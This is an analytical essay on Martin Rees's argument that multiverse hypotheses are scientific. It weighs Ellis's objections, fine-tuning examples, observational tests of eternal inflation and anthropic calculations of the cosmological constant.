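# Martin Rees's defense of multiverse hypotheses as science

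## Rees's question and the objection that other universes cannot be tested

Martin Rees, a British astronomer, has argued since the 1990s that whether other universes exist is a scientific question. He makes the case in *Cosmology and the multiverse* (2007), a chapter of *Universe or Multiverse?*, a Cambridge University Press collection edited by the cosmologist Bernard Carr. Rees accepts that direct observation cannot settle the question but thinks other evidence could. George Ellis, a mathematician and cosmologist at the University of Cape Town, disagrees in a later chapter, where he concludes that belief in other universes rests on philosophy.

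### Universes, horizons and the landscape

The word "universe" traditionally means everything there is, which would make "other universes" a contradiction. Rees uses it for the aftermath of one big bang, including the parts we cannot see, and uses "multiverse" for the whole hypothetical collection of such universes. Ellis reserves "multiverse" for spacetimes with no connection at all, and uses "multi-domain universe" for many expanding regions that share one spacetime and a common cause. Some of the best-known multiverse proposals are multi-domain universes in Ellis's sense.

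Even our own universe extends further than anyone can see. Light has had less than 14 billion years to travel since the big bang, so none has reached us from beyond a certain distance, which cosmologists call the horizon. Rees (2023), in *The multiverse*, compares it to the horizon at sea, because astronomers expect more galaxies beyond it just as we expect more ocean. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so light from some of those galaxies will never reach us.

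Two ideas from physics suggest that there might be more than this. According to the theory of inflation, space doubled in size about every 10⁻³⁶ seconds during a tiny fraction of the first second, which would explain why our universe is so large and so smooth. In the 1980s the physicists Andrei Linde and Alexander Vilenkin argued that inflation might never stop everywhere, an idea called eternal inflation. In this theory, an unstable state of empty space drives the expansion. When that state decays in some region, inflation ends there and the region becomes a universe like ours. Elsewhere the inflating space grows faster than decay removes it, so new universes keep forming without end.

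Eternal inflation alone would give many universes but not necessarily different ones. The variety might come from string theory, an unfinished attempt to unify gravity with the rest of physics by treating everything as tiny vibrating strings. The theory needs six dimensions beyond the four of space and time, curled up too tightly for us to notice. They can curl up in many ways, and each stable arrangement (a "vacuum state") has its own particle masses and forces. The Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg explains the arithmetic in his chapter of the volume, *Living in the Multiverse*. The curled-up shape typically has tens or hundreds of hole-like features, and the field threading each one can take various values. Ten values for each of a hundred features would make 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Sujay Ashok and Michael Douglas put the number of vacua somewhere between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10⁵⁰⁰, and Leonard Susskind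 named the whole set the string landscape. In *Contemporary History of Cosmology and the Controversy over the Multiverse*, the historian Kragh (2009) describes eternal inflation as a mechanism for making the universes that are possible in the landscape.

### Three examples of fine-tuning

Physicists have to measure about thirty numbers, such as particle masses and the strengths of forces, because no theory predicts them. Fine-tuning is the fact, or apparent fact, that life is possible only if some of these numbers lie in a narrow range. Rees's chapter mentions several examples, and three of them show that some fine-tuning claims hold up better than others.

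Gravity is the simplest example. Two protons repel each other electrically about 10³⁶ times more strongly than they attract each other by gravity. (Gravity dominates in large bodies only because their positive and negative charges cancel.) Rees's *Numerical Coincidences and 'Tuning' in Cosmology* (2003) gives formulas in which the characteristic mass of a star is proportional to the 3/2 power of this ratio, and a star's lifetime is proportional to the ratio itself. So if gravity were a million times stronger and nothing else changed, stars would have a billionth of their mass, and a star that now lasts ten billion years would burn out in ten thousand. Rees adds in 2007 that in a strong-gravity universe, anything larger than an insect would be too heavy to survive, and the small suns would burn out before evolution got under way.

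Rees does not regard this as fine-tuning, though, because gravity only has to be very weak. Livio and Rees (2018), in *Fine-Tuning, Complexity, and Life in the Multiverse*, suggest that a universe with gravity ten times weaker might be even more interesting than ours, with bigger stars and more time for life to evolve. So it is a little odd that Ellis puts the ratio of 10³⁶ first in a list of six numbers that, on his reading of Rees's *Just Six Numbers*, "must be fine-tuned".

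The nuclear forces look more delicate. In our universe, two protons do not stick together. When they collide inside the Sun, they fuse only if one turns into a neutron during the collision. This is very rare, so the Sun's fuel lasts for billions of years. Rees writes that if nuclear forces were slightly stronger relative to electric ones, protons would pair up so readily that ordinary hydrogen would not exist. *Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* (2009) quotes an older version of this classic argument, by John Barrow and Frank Tipler, in which the big bang burns all the hydrogen to helium, leaving none for water or long-lived stars.

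More detailed calculations have weakened the claim that hydrogen would not have survived if the nuclear force were slightly stronger. *Effects of Bound Diprotons and Enhanced Nuclear Reaction Rates on Stellar Evolution* (2021) finds that a force about 10% stronger would bind pairs of protons but only modestly change the amounts of light elements produced in the big bang. *Binding the Diproton in Stars* (2015) explains that the radiation of the early universe would break the pairs apart, and by the time it had cooled enough for them to survive, protons might be fusing too slowly for it to matter. The force would have to be about 50% stronger to produce a universe of mostly helium.

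Rees's chapter starts with the example of how stars make carbon from three helium nuclei. Two of them form beryllium-8, which decays almost at once, and the third has to hit it before it does. Stars would make far too little carbon this way if the carbon nucleus did not have an energy level at almost exactly the value needed to speed up the reaction. The astronomer Fred Hoyle predicted this level, at 7.65 million electronvolts (MeV), before experimenters found it. Some of the carbon captures another helium nucleus and becomes oxygen, and the energy levels of the oxygen nucleus affect how much carbon is left. Hoyle thought the positions of the levels in both nuclei looked like an astonishing accident.

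Although the rate of carbon production depends exponentially on the gap between the carbon level and the energy of three separate helium nuclei, simulations reported by Meißner, Metsch and Meyer (2025) in *Fine-tunings in nucleosynthesis and the emergence of life* show that, in stars with few heavy elements, the level can move by 0.3 MeV in either direction before carbon or oxygen runs short. The margin is half as wide for stars with the Sun's composition. Weinberg was never impressed by this coincidence, arguing that the force that makes beryllium-8 almost hold together should also produce a loose cluster of three helium nuclei at about the right energy. Livio and Rees themselves call the necessary tuning "not fantastic". *Fine-tunings in radiative α-particle capture on 12C at astrophysical energies* (2026) describes the tuning of the step that produces oxygen as little known.

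So none of the three clearly has to be right to many decimal places. Rees's chapter does not rely on them heavily and quickly moves on to numbers that describe the big bang, above all the energy of empty space, where the apparent tuning is far more extreme.

### Coincidence, providence or many universes

Rees sees three ways to react to a universe that seems specially suited to life. We can dismiss the fit as coincidence, invoke providence, or conjecture that our universe is one of many.

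If a short final theory fixed every physical constant uniquely, it would be a coincidence that the constants allow life. Rees thinks we could still wonder why the only possible recipe for a universe produced an interesting one. He compares this to the Mandelbrot set, a pattern that a very short formula generates and that reveals new detail however far one magnifies it. Many similar formulas produce dull patterns. A common reply is that we would not be here to ask if the universe were dull. Discover's *Why is There Life?* quotes Rees as saying that many scientists are satisfied with this "brute fact" answer. The philosopher Theodore Drange is also satisfied with it, because any combination of constants would have been one of a kind. Rees objects with a story by another philosopher, John Leslie, about surviving a firing squad.

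Drange's position is stronger than Rees allows at this point. Calling our constants surprising assumes that they could have been different, and Rees admits near the end of his chapter that the whole exercise depends on believing this. His refusal to accept a brute fact is a good reason to look for an explanation, but it doesn't show which explanation is true.

On providence Rees is brief. William Paley, the eighteenth-century clergyman, took the eye as evidence of a designer, and Darwin supplied a better account. No such account is available for the laws of physics, Rees notes, because life adapts to the laws and nothing acts back on them. He mentions the physicist and clergyman John Polkinghorne, who does see a Creator's will in them, and moves on without arguing the point. (The 2003 paper leaves providence out and lists only two responses.)

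If there are many universes with different constants, most of them may be lifeless, and observers will find themselves only in those that allow life. Rees compares this effect, called anthropic selection, to the allowance that any experimenter makes for a biased sample. It requires that there was more than one big bang and that the constants vary from one to the next, which would make what we call laws of nature "local by-laws". Nobody has established either condition. Ellis adds that the other universes must actually exist, because a merely imaginable collection explains nothing.

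### From Hoyle to the Cambridge volume

Hoyle had already suggested something similar in 1965. He wrote in *Galaxies, Nuclei and Quasars* that if the constants differ from place to place, the carbon and oxygen levels are no accident, since creatures like us can live only where those levels are suitable. In 1974 the physicist Brandon Carter described an ensemble of universes with every conceivable combination of constants, and called this kind of reasoning "anthropic". Carr and Rees collected the known examples in *Nature* in 1979. Carr (2007) recalls in *Introduction and overview* that physicists of the time regarded anthropic claims with "a certain amount of disdain". Some religious readers took the claims as evidence for a Creator, which may have added to the disdain.

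Attitudes shifted with eternal inflation in the 1980s, the discovery in 1998 that cosmic expansion is accelerating, and the string landscape a few years later. Rees presented the idea to general readers in *Before the Beginning* (1997), *Just Six Numbers* (1999) and *Our Cosmic Habitat* (2001). In August 2001 he hosted a meeting on anthropic arguments at his home in Cambridge. Further meetings followed at Stanford in March 2003 and at Trinity College, Cambridge, in September 2005. Carr assembled the volume from talks at all three, and doubted that anyone could have produced such a book ten years earlier.

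Ellis's chapter grew out of the 2001 meeting. It responds to Rees's 2001 book and 2003 paper but does not discuss Rees's 2007 chapter. This omission matters little, because Rees reused long passages of the 2003 paper in that chapter almost word for word.

### The missing causal link

Ellis argues that we can test a claim about an object only if some feature of the object affects what an instrument shows. Completely disconnected spacetimes have no causal link, even an indirect one, so nothing that happens in another such universe could change a reading in ours, however good our telescopes become or however long we wait. Science needs tests to correct wrong theories, and Ellis regards a claim beyond the reach of every test as metaphysics. He does not object to metaphysics in its place, but he wants people to know that this is what they are being asked to believe.

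This objection is hard to answer for wholly disconnected spacetimes. Ellis even doubts that the idea is coherent, because if such universes all obey common laws, something must be responsible for that, and then they are not really disconnected. The universes of eternal inflation share a spacetime and a causal past, so Ellis has to make the more modest argument that no signal will reach us from the other regions and that the physics supposed to create them is untested and perhaps untestable. He says that evidence for the right kind of inflation in our own past would change the situation.

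Rees agrees that no signal reaches us from other universes but denies that this settles the matter. The steady-state theory, which Hoyle, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed in 1948, is a precedent that supports him. It implied infinitely many regions of galaxies forever out of contact with one another, and Kragh recounts that critics complained about this. Observers still refuted the theory by counting radio sources and, in 1965, by discovering the microwave radiation left over from the big bang. They could do so because the theory also made predictions about the region we can observe. A multiverse theory would likewise have to make predictions about our region that observations could refute.

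Rees is not fully convinced that other universes exist. In *Many Universes?* (2002) he wrote that he already suspected the answer might be "yes". A year later he called the multiverse "highly speculative", and his 2007 chapter concedes that at most one of the competing scenarios can be correct and that quite possibly none is. On a panel at Stanford, someone asked the speakers whether they would bet their goldfish, their dog or their life on the multiverse. Rees said he was nearly at the dog level, and Linde said he would almost bet his life. Weinberg later offered to bet Linde's life and Rees's dog. When Rees retold the story in 2023, he expected that he, Linde and the dog would all die before the question was settled.

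Rees and his critics disagree about three kinds of evidence, none of which requires a signal from another universe. The first is a theory that passes its tests in our universe and also predicts others. The second is how typical our universe is among universes where observers could live. The third is fine-tuning.

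## Evidence from a theory confirmed in our own universe

In his chapter in Carr's volume, Rees argues that we cannot dismiss other universes merely because we will never see them. He then describes the kind of evidence that would give us a reason to believe in them. Critics sometimes treat these two arguments as one because he makes them so close together.

### Four steps past the horizon

Rees starts with galaxies that are too faint for today's telescopes. Nobody thinks these are outside science, since bigger telescopes will find many of them. He then considers galaxies beyond the horizon, which our remote descendants would see if cosmic expansion were slowing down. He doubts that waiting billions of years rather than a few decades makes any difference of principle. Because the expansion is speeding up, some of these galaxies will never come into view. Rees thinks this hardly matters either,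 since they are just as invisible today as galaxies that would appear in a trillion years. Finally, he asks whether galaxies from a separate big bang would be any less real. He calls the exercise "aversion therapy", after the treatment in which someone afraid of spiders begins with a small one far away and ends with a tarantula crawling over him.

Ellis calls this argument a slippery slope. He accepts the early steps, partly because observers whose horizons overlap ours see some of the same galaxies we do, which gives us some evidence of what they see. The later steps assume that the same kind of structure continues much further, and he says there is no evidence for that. He adds that the same reasoning would show that the universe is uniform forever in every direction, as cosmologists used to assume. This would refute chaotic inflation, Linde's version of eternal inflation, in which very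 distant regions differ from ours.

Ellis is right that the four steps are not evidence for other universes, but they don't have to be. Rees supposes that there were other big bangs and asks whether their galaxies would be real. Answering yes only shows that the question makes sense.

Stoeger, Ellis and Kirchner (2004), in *Multiverses and Cosmology*, make the better objection that Rees changes his standard halfway. The galaxies in the first two steps belong to science because we could observe them in principle, while those in the last two are supposed to belong because they are real. By that standard, anything that anyone claims is real would count as science. They suggest repairing the argument by appealing to the big bang that produced both the galaxies we can see and those we never can. A successful theory of that big bang would indirectly support the existence of both.

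The repair works, but the four steps then add little to the argument. We believe in galaxies we can never see because a well-tested theory implies them, and we would need such a theory for other big bangs too.

### A conditional that both sides accept

In his other argument, Rees imagines a future theory that explains some of the numbers in the Standard Model of particle physics that we can now only measure, or why there are three kinds of neutrinos. Physicists would come to trust such a theory. Rees says that if the same theory, applied to the beginning of our universe, predicted many big bangs, we would have as much reason to believe in them as we now have for believing in quarks or in relativity's description of the insides of black holes. We have reason to believe in these even though nobody has observed a quark on its own and no signal gets out of a black hole.

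Ellis accepts more of this argument than his conclusion suggests. He agrees that claiming a multi-domain universe exists would be reasonable if its existence followed more or less inevitably from well-established physics, but he objects that the physics is not well established. Nobody has identified the inflaton, the field that is supposed to have driven inflation, or tested its potential, the curve giving the field's energy at each possible value of the field. The theory also relies on quantum field theory far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it. Ellis wants a credible link between known physics and the proposed physics, and at least indirect evidence that the proposed fields acted in the early universe.

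Livio and Rees concede most of this. They write that no theory of particle physics is "battle tested" above the energies of the largest accelerators, and that energies were higher than that throughout the first nanosecond after the big bang. But they are more hopeful, and expect new insights in the next few decades. Ellis says that the physics "may" always be untestable, but by the end of his chapter he says that nobody can ever establish scientifically that a multiverse exists. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and it is hard to reconcile with his own account of what would change his mind.

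Ellis also asks which multiverse we are supposed to believe in. A complete description would have to state which kinds of universe are possible and how many of each kind exist. If nobody can show which collection exists, he doubts that anybody can show that one exists at all. To illustrate the problem, Stoeger and his co-authors describe a multiverse made of 10¹²⁰ identical copies of our universe. On the evidence alone, this multiverse would be preferable to a varied one, because a universe picked from it at random would be certain to look like ours. They suspect that people ignore this possibility because of a hidden assumption that whatever makes universes makes many different kinds.

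This is a strong objection to believing in "the multiverse" in general. It is weaker against Rees's conditional claim, because a theory that predicted many big bangs would have to at least partly explain how they happen, and therefore what they produce. The theory would still have to give the proportions of different outcomes, which raises the measure problem discussed in the next section.

William Stoeger, an astronomer at the Vatican Observatory, is more welcoming than Ellis when he writes alone. In his own chapter of Carr's volume, he argues that hypotheses about universes nobody can detect can be tested by retroduction, a term from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. Retroduction means inferring that something exists from the long-term success of a hypothesis that depends on it. Stoeger takes his standards of success from the philosopher Ernan McMullin. A hypothesis should fit all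 the relevant data, keep leading to productive research, connect phenomena that had seemed unrelated and agree with other established theories. If a multiverse theory met these standards over a long period, its success would be good evidence for the other universes.

Stoeger and colleagues had noticed that Rees hinted at retroduction in his 2001 book without developing it. At the time, they did not think the multiverse had this kind of support. It could explain anything already known, they wrote, but did not predict anything new. They also quoted a warning from McMullin himself that a theory can explain things well even if the entities in it are not real.

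Others in the volume argue similarly. Don Page, a cosmologist at the University of Alberta, says that we can test a theory about unobservable things through its predictions about observable ones. The steady-state theory illustrates this point. Page would prefer a multiverse theory to the best single-universe theory if it were simpler and predicted more of what we see. Weinberg holds that not everything in a theory has to be observable, as long as we can observe and test enough of it to become confident that the theory is right.

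### Does confirmation reach the other universes?

Weinberg's criterion doesn't address the possibility that a theory passes many tests while the part of it that predicts other universes contributes nothing to its success. A rival theory without that part would pass the same tests, and it is not obvious why we should believe the version that includes it.

Without quarks, the Standard Model could not explain how electrons scatter off protons. Quarks therefore meet a condition that Ellis set in *Does the Multiverse Really Exist?* (Scientific American, 2011). He allowed that we can treat an unobservable entity as verified if it is "absolutely essential" to things we have verified, and he challenged supporters of the multiverse to show that other universes are essential in this way.

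The inside of a black hole is a closer comparison. Physicists don't take seriously the idea that general relativity is right about everything outside black holes but that there is nothing inside them. No observation from outside could disprove this idea. They dismiss it because it needs an extra rule that the equations stop applying at the horizon, where, according to the theory, nothing special happens to a traveller falling through.

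*Beyond Falsifiability* (Carroll, 2018) gives a similar example, comparing general relativity with a version in which gravity becomes repulsive in the year 2100. The evidence so far supports both equally well, and both are equally falsifiable. Every sensible physicist still thinks the second far less likely, because it is more complicated with no compensating benefit. In Bayesian terms, it has a much lower prior probability, the probability we assign before looking at the data. So evidence for a theory can also support an untested part of it, provided that removing that part would make the theory contrived.

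Would inflation without other universes be contrived? In many models the inflaton moves slowly towards lower energy, like a ball rolling down a very gentle slope, and inflation ends when it reaches the bottom. Quantum effects also give it random kicks in both directions. If the slope is so gentle that the kicks outweigh the rolling, there are always some regions where the field gets kicked back up. Those regions keep inflating, so inflation never ends everywhere. (This is a different mechanism from the decaying vacuum described earlier, but it also produces new universes without end.)

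The ratio of kicks to rolling also determines the size of the density fluctuations that inflation produces. In our universe these are a few parts in 100,000, so rolling must have outweighed the kicks by tens of thousands to one during the part of inflation that produced them. If inflation was eternal in this way, the eternal stage came earlier, when the field was higher up the slope, and later expansion has stretched any traces of it far beyond our horizon. A model in which the field started lower down would fit the same observations.

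This rival needs only a different starting point, whereas the idea that gravity reverses in 2100 needs an extra rule. Livio and Rees themselves say that inflation is eternal under some assumptions about its physics but not under others. Ellis likewise said in 2011 that observations do not single out eternal inflation.

Carroll could reply that eternal inflation is common among realistic potentials, so anyone who believes in inflation should give the eternal kind substantial credence. This is reasonable, but evidence for inflation in general can raise our confidence in eternal inflation only so far. Suppose, for illustration, that inflation has a 60% chance of being eternal if it happened. Raising our confidence in inflation from 50% to 90% would then raise our confidence in eternal inflation from 30% to 54%, and even certainty about inflation would raise it only to 60%. To go higher, we would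 need evidence that distinguishes the eternal kind from the rest. Rees also needs something like the string landscape to make the constants vary, and that is itself speculative.

Rees's conditional therefore needs strengthening. If a successful theory predicts other big bangs, that prediction must also be hard to remove without spoiling the theory, and at present it is too easy to remove from inflation.

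### The argument about falsifiability

After 2007 much of the dispute was about the rules of science. Ellis complained in the 2011 article that the multiverse was more of a concept than a theory, so flexible that some version could fit any observation. He also thought it extravagant to explain one universe by supposing that a huge number of others exist. In 2014 he and the astrophysicist Joseph Silk published *Defend the integrity of physics* in *Nature*, objecting to the suggestion that a sufficiently elegant theory need not pass experimental tests.

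Carroll, a physicist then at Caltech, disagrees that scientists judge theories by the philosopher Karl Popper's standard, which is whether an observation could falsify them. When the outer planets strayed from the paths that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, proposed another planet, and found Neptune. They also proposed another planet when Mercury strayed, but this time Newton's theory was wrong.

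Carroll distinguishes five degrees of falsifiability. The lowest covers theories that no conceivable observation could contradict, from which he thinks we learn nothing about the world. The highest covers theories like general relativity, which a practical experiment could refute. The multiverse in general ranks just above the lowest, because we can imagine looking beyond our horizon but will never do it. Some versions of eternal inflation rank higher, because if new universes form often enough, one of them may have collided with ours and left a visible mark. Carroll thinks it would be very odd for a theory's scientific status to depend on how quickly universes form.

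He also answers the charge that the multiverse is extravagant. Physicists were studying inflation and string theory for other reasons when they found that these theories seemed to imply a large number of universes, so they did not just make them up to explain this one. Ellis's objection is unfair because a theory's simplicity does not depend on how many objects it includes, and we don't hold the number of stars against astronomy.

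None of this makes the multiverse easier to test. Carroll admits that a century from now our credence in it could still be between 0.2 and 0.8. Ellis calls it a productive research program and thinks it might be true. They are now mostly arguing about what the word "science" should cover, but it matters more whether any observation could change our credence in the multiverse.

### What observers have found

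Inflation should have produced gravitational waves, which would leave a faint swirling pattern in the polarization of the microwave background. In 2021, the BICEP/Keck collaboration reported that its telescopes at the South Pole had found no sign of them, which put their strength relative to the density fluctuations below 0.036. The simplest potential for chaotic inflation, in which the energy grows as the square of the field, predicts about 0.13. Observations can therefore refute particular models of eternal inflation, as they have this well-known one, but other eternal models predict much weaker waves.

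Inflation also predicts that density fluctuations are almost equally strong on all scales, but usually slightly weaker on small ones. The spectral index measures this, and would be exactly 1 if they were equally strong. The Planck satellite found about 0.965. In 2025 the Atacama Cosmology Telescope in Chile, combining its data with Planck's and with a large galaxy survey, reported about 0.974. That is still clearly below 1, as inflation predicts, but it fits less well with some models that had matched Planck's value very well. Such measurements help physicists choose between potentials, but they concern the late stage of inflation and cannot show whether an eternal stage came before it.

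A collision with another universe would be much more direct evidence. It should have left a round patch in the microwave background, slightly warmer or cooler than its surroundings. Stephen Feeney and colleagues searched the map from NASA's WMAP satellite in 2011 and found no convincing example. Their result limits the number of detectable collisions, but it doesn't rule out theories in which universes rarely form or in which later inflation erased the marks. Livio and Rees think a collision is very unlikely. Finding one would meet Ellis's demand for a causal link, because another universe would have affected our instruments. Ellis accepts that this would be real evidence, although earlier in the same article he writes that the other universes are too far away to have influenced ours.

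Ellis offers his own test that could refute a many-domain model. Space might be finite and wrap around on itself, so that anyone who travelled far enough in a straight line would return to the starting point. If this "small universe" were small enough, we would already have seen all the way around it, and there would be no room for other domains connected to ours, though wholly disconnected universes could still exist. We would see the same places in different directions, which would produce matching circles in the microwave background. When Ellis wrote his 2007 chapter, there were some hints of a small universe. The background's largest patterns were weaker than expected, and one group had reported a preliminary sighting of the circles.

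Later searches did not find the circles. The COMPACT collaboration showed in *Promise of Future Searches for Cosmic Topology* (2024) that a finite universe could still have many possible shapes. Ellis says that not finding circles is no evidence for a multiverse, since a single universe could also be too large for us to see around.

The remaining test is the curvature of space. If space is positively curved, like the surface of a sphere, it may close on itself and be finite. Stoeger, Ellis and Kirchner thought in 2004 that measurements of curvature might already count against chaotic inflation. The best data then put the total density at 1.02 times the value for flat space, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and anything above 1 means positive curvature. Ellis was more cautious in 2011, because the region we see could be curved differently from space as a whole.

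Livio and Rees oversimplify when they write that eternal inflation predicts a very small negative curvature, of about 10⁻⁴, which future measurements could check. A universe that forms as a bubble in a decaying vacuum starts out negatively curved, but inflation inside the bubble flattens it, and the remaining curvature depends on how long that inflation lasts. The figure of 10⁻⁴ comes from density fluctuations larger than our horizon, which would make even a flat universe look slightly curved, positively or negatively, so only a curvature above roughly this size would be informative.

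In *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation* (2012), which Livio and Rees cite, Matthew Kleban and Marjorie Schillo argue that what a curvature measurement implies for eternal inflation depends on its sign. A positive curvature larger than about 10⁻⁴ would count against both the decaying-vacuum and the rolling-field kinds of eternal inflation. A negative curvature of that size would count against only the rolling-field kind, and might be expected if we live in a bubble.

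The hint of positive curvature from 2004 has not lasted. The combined data that the Atacama team used in 2025 give a negative curvature of magnitude about 0.002, with an uncertainty nearly as large, which is consistent with flat space. That uncertainty is still more than ten times the curvature at which the test becomes informative.

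## Evidence from how typical our universe is

Rees thinks it may be a long time before we have a fundamental theory that could settle the matter. Until then, he suggests, we can check whether anthropic selection is a tenable explanation of the constants we measure. Selection only requires that a constant allow observers to exist. If a constant is much closer to some special value than observers need, it is over-tuned, and selection does not explain its value.

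### What counts as over-tuning

Rees's simplest example is the Earth's orbit. Eccentricity measures how far an orbit departs from a circle, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ours were very eccentric, water would boil when the Earth was closest to the Sun and freeze when it was furthest away, so it is no surprise that we live on a planet with a fairly circular orbit. Life can easily cope with an eccentricity of 0.1, though, and Rees says that one of 0.000001 would need some other explanation. If all eccentricities were equally common, only one in 100,000 of the orbits below 0.1 would be that circular. (The Earth's actual eccentricity is about 0.017, and about one in six of those orbits would be at least as circular.)

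This reasoning needs a prior distribution, meaning how common each orbital eccentricity is before we allow for selection. Astronomers can check that prior by observing other planets, but they can't observe other universes. The prior for a physical constant therefore has to come from theory, which causes most of the problems with Rees's test.

His other example is the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's suggestion that everything we see is a rare fluctuation in an infinite, eternal expanse. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so if Boltzmann were right, we should expect to be in the smallest fluctuation that could contain our experiences. That would be a single brain with false sensations of a world around it. Anyone who believes the galaxies are really there has a strong reason to reject the theory. Boltzmann's other regions are as far out of reach as other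 universes, so the example is a good precedent for using evidence to judge theories about places we cannot observe, as Rees proposes.

One parameter in particle physics appears to be tuned more finely than life requires. The Standard Model allows the strong nuclear force to violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter by an amount that depends on an angle called theta. Experiments on neutrons show that theta is smaller than about 10⁻¹⁰, although life could apparently exist with a much larger value. Physicists therefore look for a mechanism that makes theta small, and few think anthropic selection is enough to explain its size.

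### The cosmological constant

Rees's main test case is the cosmological constant, Λ. In his chapter of Carr's volume, Weinberg explains that quantum fluctuations at well-understood energies would give empty space about 10⁵⁶ times more energy than observations allow. Something has to cancel this energy to 56 decimal places, and nobody has found a symmetry that would do so. Before 1998 it was natural to suppose that the cancellation left Λ at zero, or too small to detect.

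In 1987 Weinberg asked how large Λ could be without preventing observers. A positive Λ pushes matter apart, and once it dominates, no new galaxies can form. Its energy density must therefore be less than roughly the density of matter when galaxies first condensed. Matter was denser then, so the limit is well above today's matter density. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, puts the limit at about a hundred times the value astronomers later measured.

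Rees uses a tighter limit, five to ten times the measured value of Λ. If every value below the limit is equally likely, our universe is an unremarkable one, between the 10th and 20th percentiles of those in which galaxies could form. If Λ were a thousand times below the limit, our universe would be in the lowest 0.1%, and Rees would suspect that Λ was zero for some fundamental reason or that physics favored values close to zero. But the percentile depends heavily on the choice of limit. A limit a hundred times above our Λ would put our universe at the 1st percentile.

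A sharp limit is crude anyway, because galaxy formation tails off gradually as Λ increases. A better calculation uses the formula

dP = P∗(ρ) N(ρ) dρ

where ρ is the energy density of empty space. P∗(ρ) is the prior distribution, and N(ρ) is the number of observers in a universe with that density, which physicists usually estimate from how much of its matter ends up in galaxies. Multiplying them, and scaling the result so that the total is 1, gives dP, the probability that a random observer measures a value in the small range dρ.

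The usual choice for P∗ is a flat prior, which makes all values equally likely. The justification is that the values that allow galaxies cover only a tiny part of the range that the theory might produce, and almost any smooth curve is nearly flat over such a small part. The argument fails if something in physics makes values near zero special.

Hugo Martel, Paul Shapiro and Weinberg did the calculation shortly before astronomers discovered the acceleration. They found a 5% to 12% chance of a Λ as small as the one astronomers then measured. Weinberg recalls that the editor of the *Astrophysical Journal* objected to publishing anthropic papers, so the three had to justify theirs by pointing out that it gave a strong argument for abandoning the anthropic explanation if Λ turned out to be too small. Their paper is a good counterexample to the claim that anthropic arguments only explain things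 after the fact.

Weinberg redid the calculation with newer data for Carr's volume and got a probability of 15.6%. Empty space in our universe has about 2.3 times the energy density of matter, whereas the median observer would find a ratio of 13.3. The probability depends on how big a galaxy must be to keep the heavy elements its first stars make. When Weinberg halved the radius of the region whose matter goes into such a galaxy, the probability fell to 7.2%, presumably because smaller galaxies form earlier and can tolerate a larger Λ.

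The argument had a lasting influence on physicists. *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000* (Dimopoulos, 2026) lists it with the discovery of cosmic acceleration and the string landscape as developments that changed the status of "naturalness", the expectation that every very small number in physics has a structural explanation.

### Would a tiny Λ refute anything?

Ellis objects to this kind of test, both in his chapter and in the 2004 paper by Stoeger and colleagues. If every value of Λ is equally likely, a tiny one is no less likely than any other, so it shouldn't count against the theory. Any cut-off for "too small" is also arbitrary. And if our universe failed the test, the flat prior might be wrong rather than the multiverse hypothesis.

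The point about equal likelihood is correct but incomplete. In a fair lottery, ticket number 1 is as likely to win as any other. If it belongs to the organizer's nephew, a win is still suspicious, because a rigged lottery would make that result much more likely. A tiny Λ would count against anthropic selection in the same way. Under a flat prior, the probability that Λ is at most a thousandth of the limit is 0.1%. A theory in which some principle keeps Λ that close to zero might make it nearly 100%, so the observation would raise the odds in favor of that theory about a thousandfold. If nobody had such a theory, the low value would be much weaker evidence. Comparing hypotheses this way also removes the need for a cut-off.

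Ellis's point about the prior is harder to answer, and Rees has been inconsistent about it. In 2007 he wrote that if our universe turned out to be grossly atypical, we would have to find a theory with a different prior, but would not necessarily have to give up anthropic selection. In 2018 Livio and Rees wrote that in that case we would have to abandon the hypothesis that selection explains the numbers.

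The 2007 version is more accurate, because a bad result counts against the prior and the multiverse together without showing which is wrong. This weakens the test, since a theorist can always choose a new prior afterward that makes our universe typical. The test is strong only if the prior comes from independent physics or if someone commits to it before the measurement, as Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg did. Livio and Rees say that we are far from having a theory that gives the probabilities.

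### Newer calculations

Simulations of galaxy formation have made our Λ look less typical. In *Galaxy formation efficiency and the multiverse explanation of the cosmological constant* (2018), Luke Barnes and colleagues used the EAGLE project's code, which follows gas, stars and dark matter, to simulate universes with Λ between zero and 300 times our value. Even a tenfold increase made little difference to the number of stars. Star formation in our universe peaked about 3.5 billion years after the big bang, before the expansion began to accelerate, so a somewhat larger Λ would have sped up the expansion too late to reduce star formation much. Assuming a flat prior and counting observers in proportion to the matter in stars, they found that the median observer would see a Λ 50 to 60 times larger than ours, and that the chance of a value as small as ours was about 2%.

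Daniele Sorini, John Peacock and Lucas Lombriser got a more extreme result in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (2024). They used a mathematical model instead of a simulation, which let them consider values up to 100,000 times our Λ and include all the stars that will ever form. The share of ordinary matter that becomes stars peaks at about 27%, for values between a hundredth of our Λ and our Λ. It then declines slowly, dropping below 5% only above 100 times our value. The median observer would see a Λ 539 times larger than ours, and only 0.5% of observers would see one as small as ours. Sorini and his co-authors did not consider negative values. They concluded that either the anthropic approach is wrong or other constants must vary as well.

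This is awkward for Rees because his example of "overkill precision" was a Λ thousands of times below the threshold, and our universe is now closer to that than to the factor of five to ten he relied on. But the discovery of cosmic acceleration has already ruled out the obvious rival explanation, that Λ is exactly zero, unless something else drives the acceleration. No other theory predicts the value we see. The number of stars may also be a poor guide to the number of observers, since a small galaxy can form stars and then lose the heavy elements needed for planets. A result of 0.5% is a good reason to doubt the simplest model, in which only Λ varies and the prior is flat, but it is weak evidence against multiverses in general.

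McCullen Sandora and colleagues use typicality differently, in a series of papers that began in 2019. They consider assumptions about life, such as that it needs photosynthesis or cannot arise on planets that always keep the same face to their star. For each, they calculate whether our values of constants such as the strength of gravity would be typical. If an assumption makes our universe very atypical, the multiverse hypothesis predicts that the assumption is false, and astronomers may eventually be able to check this by finding out where life exists. The approach is attractive because it predicts things we don't yet know, but it still needs a prior for each constant.

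### Letting Q vary too

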